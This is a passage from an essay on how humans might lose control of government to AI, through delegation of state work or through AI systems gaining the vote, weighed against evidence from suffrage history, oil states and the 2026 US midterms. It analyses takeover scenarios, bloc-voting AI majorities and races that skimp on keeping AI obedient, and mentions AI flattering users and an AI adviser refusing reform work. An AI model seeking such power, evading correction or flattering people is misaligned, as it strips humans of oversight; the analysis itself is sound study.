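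Commercial usefulness seems to explain only commercial rights. Neither Salib and Goldstein's proposal nor the one published by Windfall Trust depends on AI systems having the vote. An article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, notes that lawmakers can decide right by right what legal personhood includes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes registered companies that AI systems would run and humans would own, so that courts could tell who was responsible when something went wrong. The paper responds to the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans would still have the vote and could use it to tax the companies, license them or ban them from critical sectors.

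Ordinary companies have kept their commercial rights for centuries because those rights are useful, but they have not gained the vote. Russia likewise freed its serfs in 1861 but had no elected national parliament until 1906, so any economic gains in between came without a national vote. Business interests might even delay AI enfranchisement. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed listed economic self-interest among the obstacles to civil rights for digital minds, especially where people profit from those minds' obedience. They expected support to come from ethical concern and from people's attachment to particular AI systems.

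Competition also doesn't push countries towards AI voting as it pushes them towards automation. An army that refuses to use AI may lose to one that does, but it is hard to see what a country would lose by keeping its electorate human. It could refuse AIs the vote for decades and still have a modern economy. It might lose something if AI workers could move abroad and preferred countries where they could vote, but countries already compete for skilled migrants, and few let them vote in national elections on arrival.

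A government can be automated through thousands of separate purchases, but giving AI systems the vote takes an act of parliament, passed on a known date. That act would also transfer electoral power, which ordinary delegation leaves with humans. Elections are among the means of restoring human influence that matter in Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment. A country that automates its tax office can still elect a government that promises to bring the clerks back, but once most voters are AIs, such a government cannot win without AI votes.

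### Applying the two tests

If elections were only a case of delegation, AI systems should be unable to win control of a government in a country that had delegated little to them. The reconstruction makes this seem plausible because it assumes that AI voters exist only as workers, but they might exist for other reasons. For example, the country with 40 million adults might let citizens have their brains emulated at death and keep their vote, with their families paying the running costs. If 1% of adults died each year and all of them chose this, the country would gain 400,000 digital voters a year. After a century, if the living population stayed the same size, there would be as many digital voters as living ones, even if no company had made copies for profit and no ministry had handed over any decisions.

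Kulveit and colleagues' theory suggests, however, that the state in that country would still need human taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A government elected by the digital majority would depend on the people that majority had outvoted, and they could make its policies very hard to carry out. It would have to compromise with them or automate their jobs. AI voters could therefore win office without much delegation, but they would probably need a lot of delegation to rule against determined human opposition.

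The other test is whether people could lose control while all voters were still human. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, they could, since none of the changes to taxation, security or law requires an AI system to vote. But this answer also creates a problem for the reconstruction, because if delegation is enough to remove human control, AI systems that already had control would gain little from the vote and have little reason to bargain for it.

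The effect of an AI electoral victory therefore depends on whether AI systems receive the vote before or after most work is delegated to them. If they received it after taking over most of the economy and the state, their victory would only formalize a loss of control that delegation had already brought about. But if legislators enfranchised them early because they thought it unjust to refuse, the election itself could end human control of government while the state still ran on human work.

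## The view that humans would keep control

Both routes seem to require that people fail to protect themselves. Either a legislature elected by humans creates an AI majority, or ministers, owners and voters keep delegating while their own influence shrinks. Some critics doubt this would happen, because they think people would notice and at least some would have the motive and the means to stop it.

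### Voters with honest advisers

The most optimistic argument assumes that developers learn to build AI systems that reliably do what their individual users want and tell them the truth. A voter could then ask such a system whether a proposed reform would leave people with less power in twenty years. A minister could ask who would really be in charge once the department had automated its legal team. If the answer was that people would lose control, both would choose something else. Shareholders would do the same, since a company that ignores its owners is of little use to them. Voters could remove a government that dismissed the warnings, and courts could deal with the few organisations that humans no longer controlled.

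This argument assumes only that people with power want to keep it, not that they are public-spirited. A director who hands a company over to AI personally loses power.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment theory reply that individuals have less control today than this suggests. A prime minister or chief executive spends much of their time serving the institution and gets status and money in return. An AI system built for a ministry would probably serve the ministry too. An honest AI adviser might confirm that the country was losing control and that only drastic reform of the government would help, but then refuse to help plan the reform because the state did not allow its AI systems to assist with anything so disruptive.

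They also point to competition. Two rival groups might each have their own AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B asks for the same, but on condition that its humans stay in charge. If the condition slows B down and only the more powerful group survives, A survives, and no human is in charge of it.

The critics answer that the condition might put B at very little disadvantage. B's AI could pursue power exactly as A's does and let its humans decide later what to do with the gains. Keeping people alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone costs roughly 1% of world output today and that share would fall as output grew. Keeping people as comfortable as they are now would cost far more.

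In an example with invented figures, the first group to finish takes everything, and luck puts B anywhere between three months behind and three months ahead. If B can make its AI obedient without losing time, it wins half the time. If it has to stop for a month to work on obedience, it wins only when luck has put it more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If that month's work succeeds only half the time, B's humans end up in control in one case out of six. If B had to stop again for every new generation of AI, its chance would keep falling. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the work of keeping AI under control can be done once or must be repeated indefinitely, and nobody yet has evidence that settles it.

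The appeal to voters also assumes that most voters are human. Suppose *H* humans and *N* AI systems vote on whether to take back control, and every AI system votes against it. The proposal then needs the support of more than ½(1 + *N*/*H*) of the humans. In a country with 40 million human voters and 2 million AI voters, that is 52.5%. If the number of AI voters doubles every year, the threshold rises to 70% after three years and 90% after four. After five years, the humans lose even if they receive perfect advice and vote unanimously.

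The calculation assumes that AI voters vote as a bloc, as copies of one system might. If they split evenly, a bare majority of humans would be enough to win at any point.

### Control by a few people

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks gradual disempowerment is mainly a useful way of looking at two other dangers. One is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intended. The other is that a few humans will gain power over everyone else. Davidson argues that without misaligned AI, gradual disempowerment leads to rule by a few people rather than by AI.

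The argument starts from the premise that somebody will still own the machines even if people stop earning wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to their running costs. If their wages stayed high, a government could tax more than half of them and give the money to humans. Most people might still depend on a small group of owners and officials, which Davidson considers a serious risk.

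Davidson finds it harder to see how that small group could lose control as well. The leading governments and AI companies answer to perhaps a few dozen people, who would have excellent advisers and could negotiate with one another. Davidson guesses that all humans losing control despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

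Davidson also objects to treating every handover as a loss. Human officials can be selfish, narrow-minded or bad at their jobs. If AI systems were more competent and wanted what people want, keeping humans in charge might be the mistake. Chin and colleagues define control as achieving one's goals. By that definition, a minister whose AI department rebuilds the pension system as promised has more control than one whose human department cannot.

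Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that much depends on what "aligned" means. In a very strong sense, an aligned AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit accepts that such an AI would remove the problem. But people usually mean only that a system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. Such systems could faithfully carry out the aims of institutions that no longer serve people.

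In a government, it also matters whom the AI is aligned with. If it serves the state itself, officials may approve whatever it produces without having real power. If it serves the president personally, a republic is turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to fight that. Davidson is not persuaded and asks why officials in the first case would not see the problem coming and change the AI's goals.

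Kulveit's example of formal power without real power is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. It descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in what they charged and could spend the money. Today's king has no such say. The example supports Kulveit less than it seems to, because English kings lost their power in open conflict rather than by gradual change. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and a later revolution drove out James II. Still, the monarchy has kept its ceremonies for centuries since then without regaining any of that power.

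Davidson's argument about ownership depends on who may vote, although Davidson does not present it that way. Property has value only while the state protects it, and humans can tax AI earnings only while they, or voters who side with them, control the tax laws. A majority of digital voters could tax the rich owners whom Davidson expects to stay in charge.

Davidson comes close to this possibility when making the best case for the opposing side. In that scenario, people grow attached to AI rights and to the idea that AI should succeed humanity, partly because these beliefs justify what they are already doing. They also come to prefer AI systems that flatter them to ones that warn them. A minority still sees the situation clearly but could lose a vote on how to use the resources of space. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected but still thinks it unlikely.

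### Elections that no longer restrain anyone

A few people could rule without anyone abolishing elections. Rose Hadshar, who also works at Forethought, described to the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi how this might look in the United States. In her scenario, small groups inside the parties still choose the candidates, but they increasingly rely on biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates on the ballot are ones those companies like. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering better payments from the state. Voters are getting richer and go along with it, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in.

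In Hadshar's scenario, people lose the power that comes from their labour being needed, though Hadshar does not expect the United States to take the vote away from anyone. At present everyone has labour to sell, and nobody can confiscate it. Anyone who wants to stage a coup or run a company like Amazon needs many people to cooperate. With AI workers, a small group could carry out projects that almost everyone else found abhorrent, and could turn money into more workers by running more copies.

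Almost everybody would lose from this, including some of today's elites, so we might expect them to unite against it. Hadshar takes this argument seriously, and thinks AI tools might even let a large majority organise faster than ever before. But people would have less bargaining power, and they might not understand what was happening in time. It could also last longer than earlier tyrannies. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell behind its competitors, but a single dominant power would have no rival to defeat or outcompete it.

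In Hadshar's story, humans keep control, but only a few of them. For an ordinary voter, that may not be much better than government by AI. An exclusion law would not help, because every voter in the story is already human. Hadshar mentions that the oligarchs could shape what the public believes about whether AI deserves rights. Those who wanted to keep AI systems as property might encourage the belief that AI deserves nothing, while those who wanted more votes might support enfranchising AI if the new voters were loyal to them.

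### Resistance and conflict

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that most people would accept disempowerment quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe the forces that would speed it up and leave out those that would slow it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers displaced by AI will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

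Jedlička imagines two hostile blocs. "AI loyalists" would include people whose jobs and incomes depend on the AI industry, and their opponents would be people who had lost work or independence to AI. The divide could deepen because some people will grow fond of AI companions while others resent systems that watch and direct them. The conflict could start before AI is capable of replacing most workers. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how it develops. If he is right, predictions of disempowerment might help prevent it.

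He also expects countries to differ. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. Humans could therefore keep control in some countries after losing it in others. But these differences protect people only if a country that automates slowly can still defend itself against one that automates faster.

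Jedlička acknowledges that resistance can also fail. The direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and a government that crushes a revolt may be more secure for decades afterwards. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out. The delay would be dangerous if police and armies had been automated in the meantime, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Jedlička's argument therefore gives more reason for hope if people resist early.

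People can strike or riot without the right to vote, so this argument depends less than the others on who has that right. But the two blocs would also compete in elections. If the loyalists expected AI voters to support them, they would have a selfish reason to give AI systems the vote, whatever they believed about those systems' moral standing.

### The American midterms of 2026

The United States congressional elections of November 2026 are an early test. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, calls AI a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won large majorities in both houses, and the firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to be the subject of hearings and subpoenas.

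Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), and 46 of 47 according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters overturned the rezoning of some 546 acres for data centres, although the developer's deal had reportedly already fallen through.

The opposition was also well funded. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that political groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million, while pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

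All this supports Jedlička, because people used ordinary politics to organise against AI while it was still spreading. It is weaker evidence that voters would recognise and correct a general loss of control. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites one pre-election poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, and another in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The polls may not conflict, because a voter can name only one top issue but consider several issues major.

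Lundry concludes that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it voters could see. Restrictions won an average of 76% of the vote where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it did not. Voters can much more easily reject a building at the edge of town than the software that drafts a ministry's options. But some voters were worried about control itself. Mills reported on an event where Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control".

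Voters may be able to influence what happens to AI without ranking it as their top concern or understanding it well. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside certain local contests, but that the election results will have a considerable effect on AI. Hashim expects Congress to pass strict safety standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models within months, though President Trump would still have to sign the bill. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If these forecasts are right, politicians will have acted on a concern that most voters ranked well below the economy.

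None of this refutes the theory of gradual disempowerment. Every voter in the midterms was human, and the country still relied on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues would expect elections to work reasonably well in those conditions. Their theory is about what happens once a country no longer depends on its people, and no country has yet held an election in that situation.

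The results bear more directly on electoral displacement, because AI systems can get the vote only from people who already hold power. In a democracy, those people are legislators chosen by humans, and in 2026 American candidates saw an advantage in campaigning against AI. Voters in that mood are unlikely to elect representatives who would give AI systems the vote. The mood could change, and someone who votes against a data centre because of an electricity bill might feel differently about an emulation of a dead parent. But human voters are in their strongest position before any AI system can vote, because they can still refuse without needing AI votes.

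## Whether control of the vote brings control of policy

Denying AI systems the vote protects human voters only if votes decide what governments do. If votes change policy by themselves, giving AI systems the vote is dangerous even in a country that still depends on human work. But governments may listen to voters mainly because they need them as workers and taxpayers. In that case, AI systems that nobody needed would gain little from the vote, and human voters would lose their influence once AI did their work, whether or not AI systems could vote.

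The evidence comes from studies of human voters. Economists have studied how public spending changed when groups gained or lost the vote, and political scientists have measured how closely governments follow the wishes of ordinary citizens. The people in these studies had as good a claim to the vote as anyone else, and the comparison with AI voters concerns only how governments respond to votes.

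### When people gained the vote

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, so researchers can compare each state just before and just after its law. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, found that legislators changed their behaviour at once and that local spending on public health rose suddenly. The money paid for large door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide, entirely because fewer children died of infectious diseases that better hygiene prevents.

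The states that chose to let women vote might already have been doing more for children. Miller checked for this in an earlier draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), and found that child mortality did not change unusually just before the laws, and that the effects were no different in states where the Nineteenth Amendment to the US Constitution imposed women's suffrage. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) later found that disadvantaged children who grew up under women's suffrage also got considerably more education.

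Congress responded to women's suffrage before anyone knew how women would vote. In 1921, a year after the Nineteenth Amendment, it gave the federal Children's Bureau more than a million dollars a year for five years. Miller quotes a historian who thought the main reason was "fear of being punished at the polls" by women voting as a bloc. Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that some of the early gains from suffrage did not last. Politicians may have felt less pressure when no bloc vote appeared. Copies of one AI system might vote as a bloc, in which case the pressure would continue.

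The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the literacy tests that some southern states had used to stop Black citizens from registering to vote. Black registration in those states rose from 33.8% in 1964 to 56.5% in 1968. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) compared counties in these states with counties in southern states that had no such tests. Ending the tests raised a county's state funding per person by about 5% over the next decade and a half for every ten percentage points in the Black share of its 1960 population. The average county in the literacy-test states gained 12.4%, or 16.4% according to a later version of the study cited in Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015). Most of the extra money went to schools.

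Black voters won this money although they were a minority and the South had no Black governors and few Black legislators. White politicians began to court them. George Wallace, who had promised permanent segregation when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, said in 1971 that the state belonged to Black and white people alike. Cascio and Washington point out that a politician has to take one side on a bill but can give roads and schools to several groups at once.

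AI voters could win a share of the budget long before they had a majority or any AI ministers. A bloc of 2 million AI systems could decide a close election with 40 million human voters, so both parties would have a reason to offer it something, such as cheaper electricity.

*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) studied Brazilians who had the right to vote but whose votes often did not count. Voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, although 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note, and officials discarded many faulty ballots. In 1998, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used electronic machines, which showed candidates' photographs and warned people about mistakes. Fujiwara compared municipalities on either side of that threshold and found that the machines cut discarded votes by more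 than 10% of turnout. The effect was larger where more people were illiterate.

The staggered spread of the machines also let Fujiwara test their effect on state budgets. A state with 70% of its voters in large municipalities would have switched 70% of them to machines in 1998 and the rest in 2002. A state with only 20% in large municipalities would have made most of the change in 2002. If the machines affected spending, health budgets should have grown faster in states like the first after 1998 and in states like the second after 2002. Fujiwara found this reversal, and it is hard to think of an unrelated cause that would have changed direction on the same election dates.

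About a tenth of Brazilian voters gained an effective vote in this way. As a result, state spending on health care, which matters most to poorer Brazilians, rose by 34% over eight years. Less educated mothers had more prenatal visits and fewer underweight babies, while neither changed for better educated mothers.

Brazil's electoral authority introduced electronic voting machines to count votes faster and more cheaply. Poor Brazilians had not threatened a revolution to get the machines, and the machines did not make their work or taxes more valuable to the state. Fujiwara's study therefore comes closest to isolating the effect of votes alone. It also shows that a technical change in how votes are counted can change government budgets, and a rule for counting AI copies might do the same.

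### When people lost the vote

Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, but between 1870 and 1910 eleven southern states passed poll taxes, literacy tests and similar laws to keep them from using it. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different voting laws. Poll taxes and literacy tests each cut turnout by 8% to 22%. The number of teachers per child fell by 10% to 23% in Black schools but did not change significantly in white schools. Farmland rose in value by 3.5%, even though the Black population fell by 4%. Naidu estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income, while landowners gained 12%.

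This result counts against the view that dependence protects people. Southern landowners needed Black workers before and after these laws, but Black children still lost teachers. Dependence on a group's labour probably protects its members only if they can withhold it, and southern legislatures had also passed labour and tenancy laws that favoured landowners. Some workers could leave, but land values rose anyway.

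The voting laws may have mattered less than these figures suggest. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that turnout among Black and poor white southerners was already so low that the laws changed little. The fall in turnout that Naidu found counts against this. But Black southerners' votes did depend heavily on outside protection, first from federal troops and later from federal prosecutors. That protection ended in 1894, when Congress repealed the laws the prosecutors relied on. AI voters would also need somebody to enforce their right to vote, especially against the people who owned their hardware.

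### Voters who seem to get little

Comparisons between countries give less clear evidence of what votes achieve. Fujiwara cites research finding that public spending rises when countries become democratic, but also research finding no difference between the policies of democracies and autocracies.

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They compared the results with the wishes of average citizens (people with middle incomes) and the affluent (people at the 90th percentile of income), and with the positions of organised interest groups. On their own, average citizens' wishes were clearly related to policy, with a coefficient of 0.64. When all three groups were in one model, that coefficient fell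 to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. In this model, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens supported it. When support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, the chance rose from 18% to 45%.

Bashir (2015) argues in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that this method cannot reliably separate the influence of average citizens from that of the affluent, because the two groups usually want the same things. Bashir tested the method on artificial data in which average citizens had slightly more than half as much influence as the affluent. In more than a fifth of the trials, the estimate of average citizens' influence was still close to zero. Bashir also found that average citizens got the result they wanted in 47% of the 185 real cases in which the two groups took opposite sides.

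Gilens has replied that Bashir's criticism is misplaced. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), a review of 1,163 estimates from 25 studies, finds that policy follows the wishes of the rich more closely, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the statistical model. Models that include several income groups at once, as Gilens and Page's does, produce much larger gaps.

Gilens also argues that people do not have real democratic influence if they get what they want only because the rich want it too. The same would be true of humans in a country with an AI majority. They might have excellent hospitals as long as AI voters wanted humans to have them, and it would be hard to tell which group controlled policy until the two disagreed.

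Even if Gilens and Page are right, the vote is not worthless. The average and affluent Americans they compared both had the vote, so the study measured how much influence some voters have compared with others. What happened to Black schools in the South is better evidence of what can happen to people without a vote. The finding also does not support the view that dependence is what counts. People with average incomes work and pay taxes as well as vote, so if they have little influence, being needed has not given them much influence either.

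AI voters might have more influence over policy than average Americans do. Gilens and Page discuss the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large groups rarely organise because each member hopes the others will do the work. Copies of one system might not have that problem. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* mentions low turnout and lack of information as possible reasons why politicians neglect poorer people. AI systems could easily vote every time and read every bill, but poorly paid copies would have little money for lobbying.

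### Governments that do not need taxes

A test of whether voters lose influence when the state stops needing them would look at places where that need disappeared while elections continued. Oil provides the nearest example, because it can pay for a government without taxes on anyone's work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals showed the same pattern, but exports of other commodities did not.

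Oil could hinder democracy in several ways. Governments might use oil revenue to keep taxes low and fund patronage, which would reduce demands for democracy, or to pay for stronger security forces. A country might also grow rich from oil without the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy. Ross found at least limited support for each explanation, so the association between oil and less democracy is not evidence about taxation alone.

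Oil-rich countries may also differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using records that go back to 1800. If oil harms democracy, countries should become less democratic, or fail to complete a move to democracy, as they rely more on oil. An earlier version of the paper (2009) reports no such association.

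Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalyzed the same data. In the published version of *The Big Oil Change*, they accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find that oil has clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies had taken much of the oil profit in developing countries until governments began to capture it during the 1970s. This timing fits the view that dependence matters, because the harm appeared only once oil was paying for the state.

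An AI economy could resemble either period. A government that taxed AI companies successfully would be like an oil state after 1980. But Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, warn that the leading AI companies are multinationals that can move profits to low-tax countries. A government that bought its AI from abroad might lose its tax revenue from wages, collect little to replace it, and depend on foreign companies more than on its own citizens. They propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, which governments would collect where the customer is. This could replace the lost revenue, but it would not restore the state's dependence on its workers.

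Irwin and colleagues also compare this future with oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman, where they say most citizens live in abject poverty. This description doesn't fit either country well, since both are fairly rich by world standards. Their citizens have little say in government but often live comfortably, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

Elections that already work can survive oil wealth. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while natural resources helped to make them rich, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Much of the research on oil is about whether dictatorships become democracies, whereas many of the countries that may delegate government to AI are old democracies. That is some comfort, but oil replaces only taxes, while AI could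 also replace the teachers, clerks and police officers an oil state still needs.

### What carries over to AI voters

In every case where people gained the vote, they already worked, paid taxes or could revolt. The studies therefore show that the vote adds to the influence of people the state already needs. They cannot show what it would do for a group the state does not need, or how much influence it would still give people after AI had taken over their work.

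AI systems with jobs would be the most like earlier groups that gained the vote, although employers could replace any one of them overnight. The studies are less informative about copies that a sponsor runs for their votes, or emulations of dead people that their families pay to run. Retired people may be the nearest human example. They do little paid work and nobody expects them to revolt, but politicians still compete to protect their pensions. This suggests that voters can influence policy even when others depend little on their work and don't fear a revolt. However, younger voters have their own reasons to support pensions, since most have parents and expect to grow old. Few expect to become AI systems, so they would have less personal reason to support policies that benefit them.

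The studies of suffrage also mostly measured government spending. Women, Black southerners and poor Brazilians got more spending on services that governments already knew how to provide. A legislature can raise the health budget by a third without understanding medicine, but it cannot design a new pension system without people or machines that understand pensions. Voters therefore probably have more control over how much a government spends than over what its policies contain. The same limit would apply to an AI majority that relied on unwilling human officials and to human voters who relied on AI officials.

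### Votes and delegation together

The effect of AI voting therefore depends partly on how much work a country has delegated to AI. The table below assumes that AI systems hold most of the votes wherever they can vote. With a minority of the votes, they would mainly bargain for shares of the budget, as Black southern voters did after 1965.

| | Little delegation | Heavy delegation |
|---|---|---|
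| Only humans vote | Human voters hold power, though richer ones probably have more of it. They choose the government, and the state needs their work and taxes. | Voters hold power if ministers can still direct the AI systems. If not, it passes to whoever controls those systems, or to nobody. |
| AI systems hold most votes | AI voters choose the government and set its budget, but they have to bargain with the humans who staff and pay for the state. | AI voters hold power, unless the owners of their hardware control them. Other humans have neither enough votes nor work to withhold. |

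The American South after the Civil War is a partial precedent for a new majority that wins elections while its opponents keep most of their economic power. According to Naidu, 74 of South Carolina's 128 legislators in 1868 were Black, and Black legislators kept their majority until 1876. Across the South, Republican governments that relied on Black votes taxed property to pay for public schools, and sometimes had to build the school system from nothing. The vote brought control of the budget, but white opponents still owned most of the land, and they used violence and fraud to take back power as federal troops withdrew. An AI majority in a country with little delegation might be weaker in one respect, because it would do hardly any of the country's work, whereas Black southerners did much of the South's.

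The most disputed case is a country where humans vote but delegate heavily to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to lose much of their influence there, while Davidson expects at least a few owners and officials to stay in charge. The evidence on budgets suggests that ordinary voters could keep some control as well. Even if no human could write a new pension plan, a parliament could still double spending on hospitals, as long as the AI systems carried out its instructions.

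If AI systems then won a majority, humans would lose control of the budget too. The vote could therefore matter even after heavy delegation, though less than it would have earlier. The owners of the hardware might still have some control over AI voters, but legislators elected by those voters would write the laws on who may own hardware and what owners may do with it.

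## Warning signs of each transfer

Human voters have the most influence before an AI majority exists and before the state stops needing human work, so they would benefit from early warning of either change. A useful warning sign is one that people can observe, that appears well before reversal stops being practical, and that seldom appears in countries where no transfer of control is coming.

Early warning signs tend to be less reliable than late ones because they usually have more innocent explanations. As an invented example, suppose that 2 in 100 countries will lose control of government to AI voters within 30 years. If courts allow AI systems to own property in 90% of those countries and in 10% of the others, a country with such a ruling has only about a 16% chance of losing control. If a government bill to give AI systems the vote appears in 80% of the countries that will lose control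 and in 0.5% of the others, a country with such a bill has about a 77% chance.

### Belief in AI minds

The electoral route would probably begin with people coming to believe that AI systems have minds, a belief pollsters can track cheaply. In a survey that Caviola and Saad cite, AI researchers and members of the US public gave the same median estimate, 2050, for the year by which AI with subjective experience is as likely as not to exist.

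In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts what would follow the creation of digital minds. The group included 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 people from AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. For the questions about society, the experts had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

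Within ten years of that event, they expected a substantial part of the public to believe in digital minds, though with a lot of disagreement. They expected moderate support for protecting digital minds from basic harms but only limited support for full civil rights, and they were divided on whether such rights would become a major political issue. Civil rights include more than voting, and someone could favour free speech for an AI system but oppose letting it vote, so pollsters looking for early warning should ask about voting separately.

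The experts also expected digital minds to multiply much faster than support for their rights. Their median estimate was that within five years of the first one, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Most of the experts doubted that minds with enormous individual capacities would make up much of that total. If they are right, hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist before many people want them to vote, and they could be a majority in the first election open to them. Growing support for AI voting would then give much less warning than in the earlier example, where 2 million AI voters took about five years to outnumber humans.

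Public opinion can also be a poor guide to what legislatures will do. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes a poll in which 60% of people in Utah at least somewhat supported protecting the Great Salt Lake by giving nature legal rights. But in 2024, the Utah House voted 58 to 11 for a bill that forbids recognising bodies of water or AI systems as legal persons. Majority support for AI rights in a poll might have just as little effect on legislation.

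What AI systems say about themselves is even easier to observe, but it is weaker evidence. Most of the experts expected a sizeable number of digital minds to claim, without prompting, that they have experiences or deserve legal protection. They thought only a minority of systems without experiences would falsely make such claims, but in a huge population even a small minority could be many systems.

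### Personhood, property and the courts

Legal changes leave public records, so they are easier to verify than changes in belief. According to Liebman, no court or government has recognised an AI system as a legal person, with one doubtful exception. In 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at a technology investment conference that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. Citizenship is normally a late step towards the vote, but Saudi Arabia never released any documents to support the announcement, which was probably a publicity stunt.

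A court that recognised AI personhood would probably reason by analogy. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks some form of AI personhood will eventually win political recognition, and that one argument for it could build on the rights of business corporations. In a 2025 copyright case, however, a US federal appeals court held that an AI system cannot be the author of a work. Lawyers would notice at once if courts changed direction, but a ruling in favour of AI on copyright or property would be weak evidence that AI systems were about to get the vote, since companies have long owned property without voting.

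AI systems could also gain control of property without any ruling. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that laws denying AI systems personhood do not settle whether they may run a corporation, which is already a legal person. A company register would show little of this control, because a human director can sign off on whatever an AI system decides.

### Exclusion laws

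Legislators in 12 American states have introduced exclusion bills since 2022. By September 2026, only Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had enacted theirs, according to AI Frontiers. Oklahoma's bill passed the state House 94 to 2 but went no further. Wisconsin's would have barred AI systems from marrying or holding any other legal rights.

The four laws differ in strength. Idaho's forbids granting personhood to AI systems, and Utah's forbids courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature from granting or recognising it. North Dakota's bill began as a similar ban, but Liebman notes that legislators turned it into a general definition of "person" for interpreting statutes. Tennessee's law, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, also defines "person", and excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines. By a strict count, only Idaho and Utah have banned AI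 personhood outright.

These laws barely address voting. Idaho's two-sentence statute, as given in Justia's *Section 5-346* (2023), does not mention voting or public office. Utah's covers them at most indirectly, by defining legal personhood to include an individual's legal rights. At a Utah Senate hearing, the right to vote came up only when a senator asked how anyone could give it to a cow. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin list specific prohibitions, such as marrying, owning property and holding corporate office.

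The early debates were often about animals and nature. Tammy Nichols, the Republican who sponsored Idaho's bill, said the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it was worried about rights for farm animals. She had no examples of the problem from Idaho and called the bill "proactive". Walt Brooks, Utah's Republican sponsor, talked about a river in Brazil and an elephant in a New York zoo. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri later copied Utah's list of 11 excluded categories, which includes weather and astronomical objects. Several similar bills may therefore mean only that states are copying one template.

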